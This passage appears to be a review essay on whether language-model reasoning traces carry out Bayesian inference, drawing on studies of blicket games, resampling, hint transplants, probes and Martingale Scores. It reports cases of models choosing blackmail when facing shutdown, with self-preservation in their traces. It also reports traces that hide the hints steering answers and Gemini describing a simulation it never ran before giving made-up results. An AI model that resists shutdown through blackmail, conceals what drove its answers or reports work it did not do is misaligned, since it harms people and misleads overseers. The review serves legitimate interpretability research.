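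*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game. A model could put objects on the machine or take them off for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. Models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse when the machine needed all the blickets together than when any one was enough. A program that always made the most informative move solved both versions perfectly, so the first isn't inherently harder. Adults show the same preference for the rule that any one cause is enough, while four-year-olds infer that all are needed when the evidence supports it.

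The researchers also gave four models the observations that the program had collected, which rule out every hypothesis except the true one. GPT-4o still did worse on the rule that needed all the blickets. A prior favouring single causes, which models might learn if such causes are more common in their training text, can't explain this gap, because with such evidence Bayes' rule gives the true hypothesis a posterior probability of 1 unless its prior was zero. GPT-4o must therefore have failed to consider the right hypothesis, or failed to see that the others contradicted the evidence.

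GX-Chen and colleagues then made the model search explicitly by asking it for many different hypotheses, each written as a short computer program, and discarding duplicates. They weighted the rest equally and asked the model to choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. After each move, they ran the programs and removed those that predicted the wrong result. With enough initial hypotheses, the gap between the two rules disappeared.

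Discarding duplicates matters because a skewed sampler can go many draws without producing a particular hypothesis. If the model proposes a hypothesis 2% of the time, 16 independent draws will miss it in 72% of cases. Requiring 16 different hypotheses covers more of the space, but giving them equal weight replaces the model's own prior with a flat one. A flat prior suits a test in which either rule may apply, but in the workshop it would discard the repair records and raise the motor's probability after a click from 0.3 to 0.6.

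The improvement shows that the model could write the correct hypothesis when the procedure pushed it to produce different ones. In its unaided traces, the model therefore considered too few hypotheses, checked them unreliably, or both. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it changed the proposals, the checking and the choice of moves at once.

This counts against the idea that unaided traces come close to the posterior on this task, but it doesn't rule out that they sample from it poorly. A short chain that starts from a favourite hypothesis would also be biased, as Dasgupta and colleagues found in their simulations of human judgement. Among the models that received the program's observations, DeepSeek's reasoning model was an exception. It was close to perfect even on the harder rule, so a long trace may be able to eliminate hypotheses when the evidence is already complete.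 When the same model had to collect its own evidence, it sometimes explored less efficiently than random moves would have.

### Removing a step and rerunning the rest

All of this evidence concerns what models write or how well they perform, but the procedural claim also requires that the written candidates affect the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) test such effects in *Thought Branches* by resampling. To measure a sentence's effect, they cut the trace just before it and let the model write the rest again, typically 100 times. They then compare the final answers from runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning with those from runs that contain the original sentence.

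Models often restate an idea after it is removed. If the researchers cut the sentence "it could be the fuse" from a trace and the model writes much the same thing two lines later, simply comparing runs with and without the original sentence will make the idea look unimportant. So they cut the idea again wherever it returns. They call the number of cuts needed to get rid of it its resilience, and they measure the effect of removing it in runs where it never reappears.

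One test of the method used a fictional scenario in which a company is about to shut down an AI system that has access to embarrassing emails. Four open-weight models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their traces sometimes mentioned self-preservation. Sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four cuts, and removing them hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. A reason that is prominent in a trace may therefore have little influence on what the model does.

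The same study suggests that inserting a handwritten bad candidate into a trace, to see whether the model drops it, may be a misleading test of the procedural claim. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or suggested alternatives, the effects on the final decision were close to zero. Sentences copied from other traces also did little. The effects were much larger when they let the model write many possible next sentences and chose one with the desired meaning, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped completely. So if a model ignores "perhaps it's the battery" after an experimenter types it in, the reason may only be that the sentence was out of place.

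### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Earlier studies by Turpin and others and by Chen and others found that a hint in the question can change a model's answer without appearing in its trace. One explanation is that the model settles on the hinted answer and then makes up a justification. Macar and colleagues looked for a more gradual effect in a 14-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

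They gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each version 100 times. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question *without* the hint, along with the first sentence of this trace, and had it finish the trace 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

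The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted piece got longer. On most questions the increase was gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in traces written with a hint. This suggests that the hint affected which facts the model recalled and how readily it reconsidered. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as a real but biased process rather than a justification added afterwards.

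If the model reconsiders a hinted explanation less often, then in rejection sampling terms it would be accepting that candidate at a higher rate. Suppose a customer says his brother suspects the battery, and this raises the model's chance of accepting that explanation, once proposed, from 0.1 to 0.3. The battery would then make up 43% of its answers instead of 20% and become the most common answer, though each trace would still look like a normal diagnosis.

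The gradual rise should be interpreted with some caution, because the experimenters selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. The start of any trace that ends in B will tend to lead towards B, with or without a hint. The transplant does show that the text alone can pass on the bias after the hint is gone. It doesn't show that the model was wrong to respond to the hint, since a professor's opinion is evidence that a Bayesian should take into account. The trace is at fault because a reader can't see that the model used this evidence.

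### Right answers from invalid traces

A stronger challenge comes from models that give right answers after invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial grade-school math problems for which a program can check every step. Models that learned from traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace but still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, so they can't have reached those answers by following the written derivations.

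The experiment shows that a model *can* learn to answer without using the meaning of its trace. It doesn't show that ordinary models do so, because swapped traces are useless and training on them encourages the model to ignore them. In the same paper, after normal training, the validity of the trace and the correctness of the answer almost always matched on familiar problems, but matched less often on problems that needed more steps than those in training. The paper notes that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

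Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, report a test in the other direction. They cut the traces of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to solve GSM8K problems at every tenth of the length, and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each cut. This probability rose along the trace in nearly all training runs, so the models had not settled on their answers at the start.

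They also replaced each trace with one of similar length from a different question. The probability of the original answer fell by around 0.6 for the RLVR-trained Llama models and around 0.9 for the Qwen ones. If the traces had only provided extra tokens for hidden computation, the swap should have made little difference.

Both results show that the answer depends on the text, but it could depend only on the last line. A grade-school solution usually states the answer there, as in "the total number of sheep is 260". A model that only copied the last number would also become more certain towards the end, and a swapped trace would give it the wrong number to copy. Testing whether the earlier steps matter would require changing them and letting the model write the rest again, as Macar and colleagues do.

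Sullivan and Koller mainly studied another problem, how language drifts during RLVR. This training rewards only the final answer, so the words in the trace can change meaning. One of their Llama models was asked the price of grooming a dog, which was $100 before a 30% discount. It wrote that the *dog* cost $100, subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. Someone checking whether each statement is true would reject this trace, although the calculation is sound.

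### Answers settled before the trace ends

In large models, the answer sometimes seems to be fixed long before the trace ends. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its trace, using the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The researchers trained a probe, a small network, to predict the answer from the model's internal states. They also cut off the trace and had the model answer at once, and they used a separate language model to check whether the partial text indicated an answer.

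If the first two methods find the answer much earlier than the third, the model keeps writing out its deliberation after its internal states predict the answer. The researchers call such reasoning performative. They measured how performative it was by the difference in how the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose over the trace. A value near zero means that both rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
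|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The traces contributed more on the harder questions. In one recall question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1's trace went through each of the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed nearly constant at above 90%. The comparison didn't affect the result, although it looks careful in the text. In a Python question, by contrast, the trace first favoured an answer that was correct only for an older version of the language. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the trace pointed out this error.

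A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that early certainty is consistent with it. If the model already has a sharp posterior after reading the question, further samples should all agree. This fairly describes amortised inference, but it implies that the trace isn't doing the inference on these questions.

Backtracking offers a more direct test, since rejecting a candidate should go with a change in belief. Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux. These made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other traces. The researchers write in their abstract that such turns occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in belief, which is a stronger claim than this roughly twofold difference supports. The turns also didn't reliably coincide with the shifts.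 On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a change in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one. The pattern depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead.

This is roughly what we would expect if "Wait" and "actually" sometimes mark a rejected candidate and sometimes only imitate the style of reasoning. It also fits the token-replacement experiments, in which inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made a model less accurate. Outside researchers can't run such probes on closed models.

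### Trace length and difficulty

In rejection sampling, the average number of proposals is 1 divided by the probability of the evidence, so surprising evidence takes longer to explain. If a machine in the workshop stays silent 70% of the time and clicks 30% of the time, a sampler would need 1.4 proposals on average to explain silence and 3.3 to explain a click. If traces work this way, they should be longer for questions with more surprising evidence.

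In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes to test the general link between trace length and difficulty. They trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solved it. The number of steps A* takes measures exactly how much search a maze requires.

On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its trace roughly followed the length of the A* search. On mazes built by a different method, this relationship disappeared. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is, not how much computation it needs.

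The conclusion seems right for this model, but the model was small and learned only to imitate search records, with no reinforcement learning to reward it for finding a path. It failed on 95% of the empty grids, so it was no longer running a working search there, and the length of its traces is weak evidence of how a successful search would behave. The study does show that a long trace doesn't imply that the model considered many candidates.

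In the blicket game, GX-Chen and colleagues found a modest negative correlation between response length and accuracy across combinations of model, prompt and rule. Some models may write more when they have trouble with a problem, so the extra length didn't necessarily cause the errors. But the result doesn't support the idea that each additional token brings the answer closer to the posterior.

### Steering an answer without describing its cause

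Cases of hidden hints and misleading reasons show that a trace often explains the model's behaviour poorly, but not that the trace has no effect on that behaviour. Macar and colleagues distinguish between text that accurately describes why a model gives an answer and text that helps cause the answer. A trace can help cause an answer even if it describes the reasons for it inaccurately.

In their study of job applications, for example, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, which suggested the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their traces. But the name affected which other sentences appeared, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified, and those sentences affected the decision. In a comparison of Black women with White men on eight résumés,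 differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. This indirect effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés, and its share was estimated by regression, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The same distinction applies to sampling. The procedural claim doesn't require the model to give its true reason for keeping or dropping a candidate. Suppose a model drops the battery because of the click, but writes that the battery looks new. If it would have kept the battery more often for a silent machine, it is still weighing the candidate by the evidence. An experimenter could discover this by changing the symptom and counting how often the model keeps the battery, but not by reading the model's explanation.

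## Whether probabilities and beliefs follow Bayes' rule

Experimenters can check the distributional claim from a model's outputs without reading its traces, so they can include closed models. Bayes' rule also restricts how a belief can change, so they can test a model by tracking its belief over time, even if they don't know the correct posterior.

### Consistency between conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors* first checks whether the probabilities that models state obey the basic rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone betting by those probabilities should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets, one on each event, that together return $1. They would lose $0.10 whichever event happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

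The experimenters asked Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct about future events in 30 scenarios. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could usually build a Dutch book from a model's answers in more than half of the cases. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, they could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini and in one scenario for Gemma.

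Any discrepancy allows a Dutch book, so the high rate doesn't mean the probabilities were far apart. But the distributional claim is about many separate runs. If a model's probabilities shift between conversations, its answers may not come from a single posterior.

### Posteriors reached by arithmetic

To compare models' stated probabilities with a known posterior, the same researchers built ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about invented proteins that no model could have memorised. Each puzzle has eight kinds of protein. The prompt gives the prior probability of each kind, the distribution of its properties, and how each of six experiments measures those properties. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, states a probability for every kind of protein, and repeats this up to six times. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior.

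Five open-weight models attempted the simple version without reasoning, and all of them ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it on they came close to the exact posterior and stayed close as results accumulated.

A smaller example with four proteins shows how Gemma-4-31B-it did this. The priors are equal, and an experiment measures one property as −1.47. For Xylocorein, this property is normally distributed with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the likelihood of the result is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, which gives a likelihood of 0.012. The other two proteins have likelihoods close to zero. Dividing each likelihood by their total gives posteriors of 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.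 Without reasoning, Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula, evaluated it for each protein and answered 0.967 and 0.033.

The model reached this Bayesian answer by calculation rather than sampling. It multiplied priors by likelihoods and divided by the total, as the technician did in the workshop table. The errors the researchers found were arithmetic mistakes and traces that reached the length limit before the final division.

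More thinking also stopped helping once the calculation was finished. The models typically went on checking a correct posterior for thousands of tokens.

The paper's other task, the game 20 Questions, has no external posterior because the set of possible animals is open-ended. The researchers instead asked each model how well every animal fitted each answer, multiplied those judgements, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers. Reasoning made the models much more self-consistent, and Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This tests only whether a model combines its own likelihoods correctly, so a model with false beliefs about animals could still pass.

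### When the posterior has no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the posterior. A program has to approximate it, for instance by drawing many random proteins of each kind and averaging how well they predict the results. The table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers in one example. The correct values are close Monte Carlo estimates.

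| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed a Monte Carlo estimate. It couldn't run the simulation, but it described drawing the samples and reported a result anyway, and the numbers were badly wrong. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned about which proteins could plausibly give the results and assigned two of them a probability of zero. This is a serious error in Bayesian reasoning, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein,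 and its answers were close to correct.

In this experiment, the model sampled by running Python code, and its text only described the sampling. This is one example, and Google's interface shows only a summary of Gemini's trace, so the full trace may have contained more calculation. Because it couldn't run code, Gemma-4-31B-it went straight to a rough numerical approximation.

### Stated probabilities and answer frequencies

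A model that writes "Xylocorein, 0.967" has stated a posterior probability. The distributional claim also requires it to name Xylocorein in about 967 of 1,000 runs, but a model that has just calculated 0.967 is more likely to name it every time.

"Which part is faulty?" calls for the best guess, so a model that always answers "fuse" may still represent the posterior accurately. A prompt for a sample would be "pick a part at random, according to how likely each is to be faulty."

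Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, provide some evidence on answer frequencies. Their game has four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and green 10%, and the other three are equally likely to light up red or green. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. In this study, "sampling" means choosing buttons to gather evidence, not drawing explanations from a posterior, and "inference" means the final judgement.

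The posterior is easy to calculate. If the first press of button A gives red, the probability that A is the right button rises from 0.25 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375. The best possible player names the right button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each and named the right button in about 61% of them, roughly as often as the best models.

To separate the two skills, the researchers calculated how often the best possible final judgement would have been right, given the evidence each player had gathered. The inference loss is how far the player's actual score fell below that rate, and the sampling loss is the shortfall due to the gathered evidence itself. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. The table gives their average losses at high effort.

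| Player | Lost by gathering poor evidence | Lost by judging it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points compared with low effort, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because the final judgement benefited more even though the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote less for it (roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens) than when choosing buttons (8,000 to 12,000).

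Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices. In this formula, a player with perfect memory names each button with a probability proportional to the button's posterior probability raised to a power κ. At κ = 0 the player ignores the evidence, at κ = 1 the answer frequencies match the posterior, and at very high κ the player always names the most probable button. This is the power distribution applied to answers instead of texts. In the workshop example, κ = 3 would turn the posterior of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 into answer frequencies of 0.05, 0.78 and 0.17.

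Weak models had a κ near zero, and reasoning usually raised it. As κ rises to 1, the answers get closer to the posterior, but as it rises further they move away again, towards always naming the most probable option. For gpt-oss-20b, κ was near zero at low effort and far above 1 at high effort.

The small inference losses also suggest that the models mostly chose the most probable button instead of sampling from the posterior. Suppose one button has a posterior of 0.8 and the other three share the rest equally. A player who always chooses the most probable button is right 80% of the time, and one who matches the posterior is right 65% of the time. Matching would therefore lose 15 percentage points here, so an average loss of 2.9 is hard to reconcile with frequent matching. The models had good reason to choose the most probable button, since the game awarded 100 points for a right answer and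 deducted 100 for a wrong one. But on this task, thinking longer seems to have given the models better knowledge of the posterior while producing answers that were not distributed like it.

Reasoning also improved how the models combined evidence. At low effort, several gave too much weight to the earliest or latest results. With extended reasoning, they came closer to weighting all results equally, as Bayes' rule requires here.

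### Why a Bayesian's belief has no predictable direction

Before the technician presses the start button, she gives the battery a probability of 0.6. A click, which has a probability of 0.3, would lower this to 0.2. Silence, with a probability of 0.7, would raise it to 0.771. Her expected belief after the test is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.771 = 0.6, which is what she believes already. The same holds for any explanation h and any evidence e:

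Σ P(e) × P(h | e) = Σ P(h, e) = P(h),

where the sums run over everything she might observe. Statisticians call this the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present belief. The belief may well change a great deal, but nobody can predict the direction from the belief itself. If the technician expected to be more confident in the battery after the test, she should be more confident now.

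Researchers first applied these ideas to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Drift to Coherence* that Xie and others explained such learning as implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden concept, while Falck and others found that models violated the martingale property on synthetic tasks and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general. However, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) report in *Martingale Score* that Gupta and others found that models can follow Bayesian updating after enough coin flips, despite a biased prior. These studies concern examples that a user supplies and provide little evidence about text that a model writes for itself.

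In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text, without reasoning in between. The model's earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the average probability of each option should have stayed constant. Instead, it drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers at the start largely removed the drift. The researchers point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

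### The Martingale Score

A reasoning trace adds no new evidence, so an ideal reasoner's belief would not change while it wrote one. A real model may be unable to predict how a calculation or an argument will turn out, so we can treat each finished step as a new observation. The martingale property then applies to the steps of a trace, which means that the model's expected belief after the next step should equal its current belief. If a model leans towards "yes" and can be expected to lean further after more reasoning, its first belief was too weak or its reasoning is biased.

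In the *Martingale Score* experiments, the researchers recorded a belief b between 0 and 1, recorded the change Δb that followed, and fitted a straight line over many questions:

Δb = β0 + β1 × b + error.

The slope β1 is the Martingale Score, which equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. If the expected change is zero at every level of belief, the covariance is zero and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A slope of zero does not prove that the martingale property holds, since beliefs that all rose by 0.1 would violate it and still give a slope of zero.

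The questions came from three domains: event forecasts from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, reasoned step by step. GPT-4o also served as a separate judge, which read the steps and gave a probability after each one. Each of the six models ran with no system prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

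This made 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain, and the score was positive in 51 of them.

| Domain | Reported mean score | Range across models with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.002 to 0.076 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.050 to 0.142 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 0.068 to 0.103 |

The mean for paper acceptance seems to have been calculated without the signs of the scores. Averaging the published figures with their signs gives about 0.057. All three negative scores come from this domain and from the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. This is odd, because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

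These numbers apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over many steps. If a score of 0.10 held for ten steps, a belief that started 0.1 above the average would be expected to end about 0.26 above it.

### What a sampler would do

Suppose a model estimates a probability by drawing explanations, and its early belief is a rough version of its final one. Let f be the final belief, and let the early belief b be f plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to f. The change is then f − b, which is minus the error. If the error has variance σ², the slope is

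−σ² / (Var(f) + σ²).

This slope is always negative, because beliefs that start too high by chance tend to come down. Suppose the true posteriors for a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the early belief is the share of "yes" among n draws and the final belief is the true posterior, the slope is −2/(n + 2), or −0.17 for ten draws. If the final belief instead includes only one more draw, the slope is much smaller in size, at −2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), or about −0.015 after ten draws. A sampler could correct for its small number of draws by reporting a belief closer to 0.5, which would make the slope zero.

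A model might instead sample one explanation from the posterior and spend the rest of the trace supporting it. A belief of 0.6 in "yes" would then rise to 1 in 60% of traces and fall to 0 in the others, so the average would stay at 0.6 and the slope would again be zero. But if the model always supported the more likely answer, a belief of 0.6 would rise to 1 and a belief of 0.4 would fall to 0.

| What happens to the belief | Slope from start to finish |
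|---|---|
| The model draws more samples after the first ten | −0.17 |
| The trace argues for one answer drawn from the posterior | 0 |
| The trace always argues for the likelier answer | +0.50 |

A Markov chain that starts from a suggested explanation would also produce a negative slope, because its early draws favour the starting point and its later ones return towards the posterior. The positive scores are therefore evidence against the idea that the model was collecting samples and averaging them in these traces. The traces look more like those of a model that settles on the explanation it favours.

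### Hedging, judges and temperature

One could object that the slope can be positive without any bias in the conclusion, because models often open with a neutral survey of both sides and reveal their view later. For example, the first paragraph might suggest a probability of 0.55 when the model's view was 0.7 all along. If so, later beliefs should be more accurate, and there is some sign of that, since beliefs moved slightly towards the truth on average.

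The forecasting results are harder to explain as harmless hedging, which wouldn't make forecasts worse. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant 0.5 scores 0.25. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25. He et al. treat this link as causal, but it is a correlation between experimental conditions, and they couldn't establish it for paper acceptance.

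The judge is probably the weaker point, but purely random errors by the judge can't explain positive scores. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that such errors push the slope below zero, by the same algebra as the sampler's early errors, so they would hide entrenchment.

But this judge's errors may well be systematic. It saw all the steps of a trace at once, and its instructions were to report its own belief as an outside observer. It could therefore have used the final answer to fill in the earlier beliefs, for example 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a trace that ends in "yes", and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for one that ends in "no". Beliefs above 0.5 would then always rise and those below it would always fall, whatever the traces were like. Other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78),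 as did two people on about 20 problems each (0.88 and 0.72), but this agreement doesn't rule out a bias they all share.

Sampling temperature is another possible cause. Most of the models ran at 0.1, where they nearly always pick the most likely token, so their traces could hardly have sampled explanations in proportion to their probabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at temperature 1 for technical reasons, and its scores averaged about 0.04, 0.12 and 0.09 in the three domains, no lower than the other models' scores. This is only one model, but its results suggest that low temperature isn't the only cause.

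Finally, the study didn't systematically examine models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. DeepSeek R1 was the only one in the main comparison, and it was significantly less entrenched than the others, though all nine of its chain-of-thought scores were still positive, from 0.012 to 0.069. The results mostly describe older models that were prompted to think step by step, so today's reasoning models could behave differently.

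### Overreaction to new data

Akke and colleagues did study newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, with reasoning switched on, and found the opposite sign. The models searched for the best protein or chemical reaction over ten rounds, choosing a batch of experiments in each round and seeing the results before choosing the next. A judge model estimated from each round's trace how strongly the tested model believed that each component belonged to the best protein or reaction.

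The researchers corrected the slope for random reading errors by using the belief from one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. They tested the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly but whose beliefs they could read only with noise. The uncorrected score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002.

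Their second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a Bayesian, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. In the workshop, pressing the button lowers uncertainty from 0.54 to an expected 0.44, a fall of 0.10. Movement is 0.24 after a click and 0.044 after silence, and the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is also 0.10.

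For the real models, the corrected slope was negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty in every version of the prompt and at every round. The models updated too much on a few new results, most of all after the first batch.

This doesn't contradict the positive scores within traces, because the earlier study followed a single trace with no new data, whereas each round here starts a new trace after new data have arrived. It doesn't support the sampling account either, even though that account predicts negative slopes. If each trace gave a noisy estimate based on a few fresh draws, the noise would be independent from round to round and the correction would remove it, but something more persistent remained after the correction.

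### Looking for the model's own belief

A judge's estimate shows how the text affects a reader. An experimenter can find out what the model itself would answer partway through a trace by restarting the model from that point, making it answer immediately, or reading its internal states.

Restarting can't test the martingale property. If we define the belief at some point as the share of continuations that end in "fuse", then the share at the next step, averaged over everything the model might write next, equals the share now, because both count the same continuations. Even the program that prints a limerick and then tosses a coin would pass this test. A forced answer or an internal reading can fail it, because the model's answer now may differ from the one it would reach by continuing.

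A few informal experiments tested all three methods on simple arithmetic questions with three options. They used five versions of the open-weight model Qwen1.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason. No model got more than half of the questions right without a trace, but all except the smallest got at least 79% right with one.

On questions that a model had answered correctly, nearly all continuations reached the right answer wherever in the trace the experimenter restarted the model, except with the smallest model. But when the experimenter forced the models to answer 60% to 80% of the way through, they did barely better than at the start. Probes trained on the models' internal states gave the three options nearly equal probability until the model worked out the final number in the trace. The experimenter found little evidence that the models held a belief about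 the answer and revised it as they reasoned.

This null result is limited to weak models and easy arithmetic, and a better probe might have found more. We would also expect it when a model has to calculate the answer. If the question is to add 10 to 50, multiply by 100 and divide by 50, a model that has reached 6,000 has made progress but has no reason to prefer one option until it does the division. But when the larger model DeepSeek-R1 was given recall questions, Boppana and colleagues' probes could often read its answer long before the trace ended.
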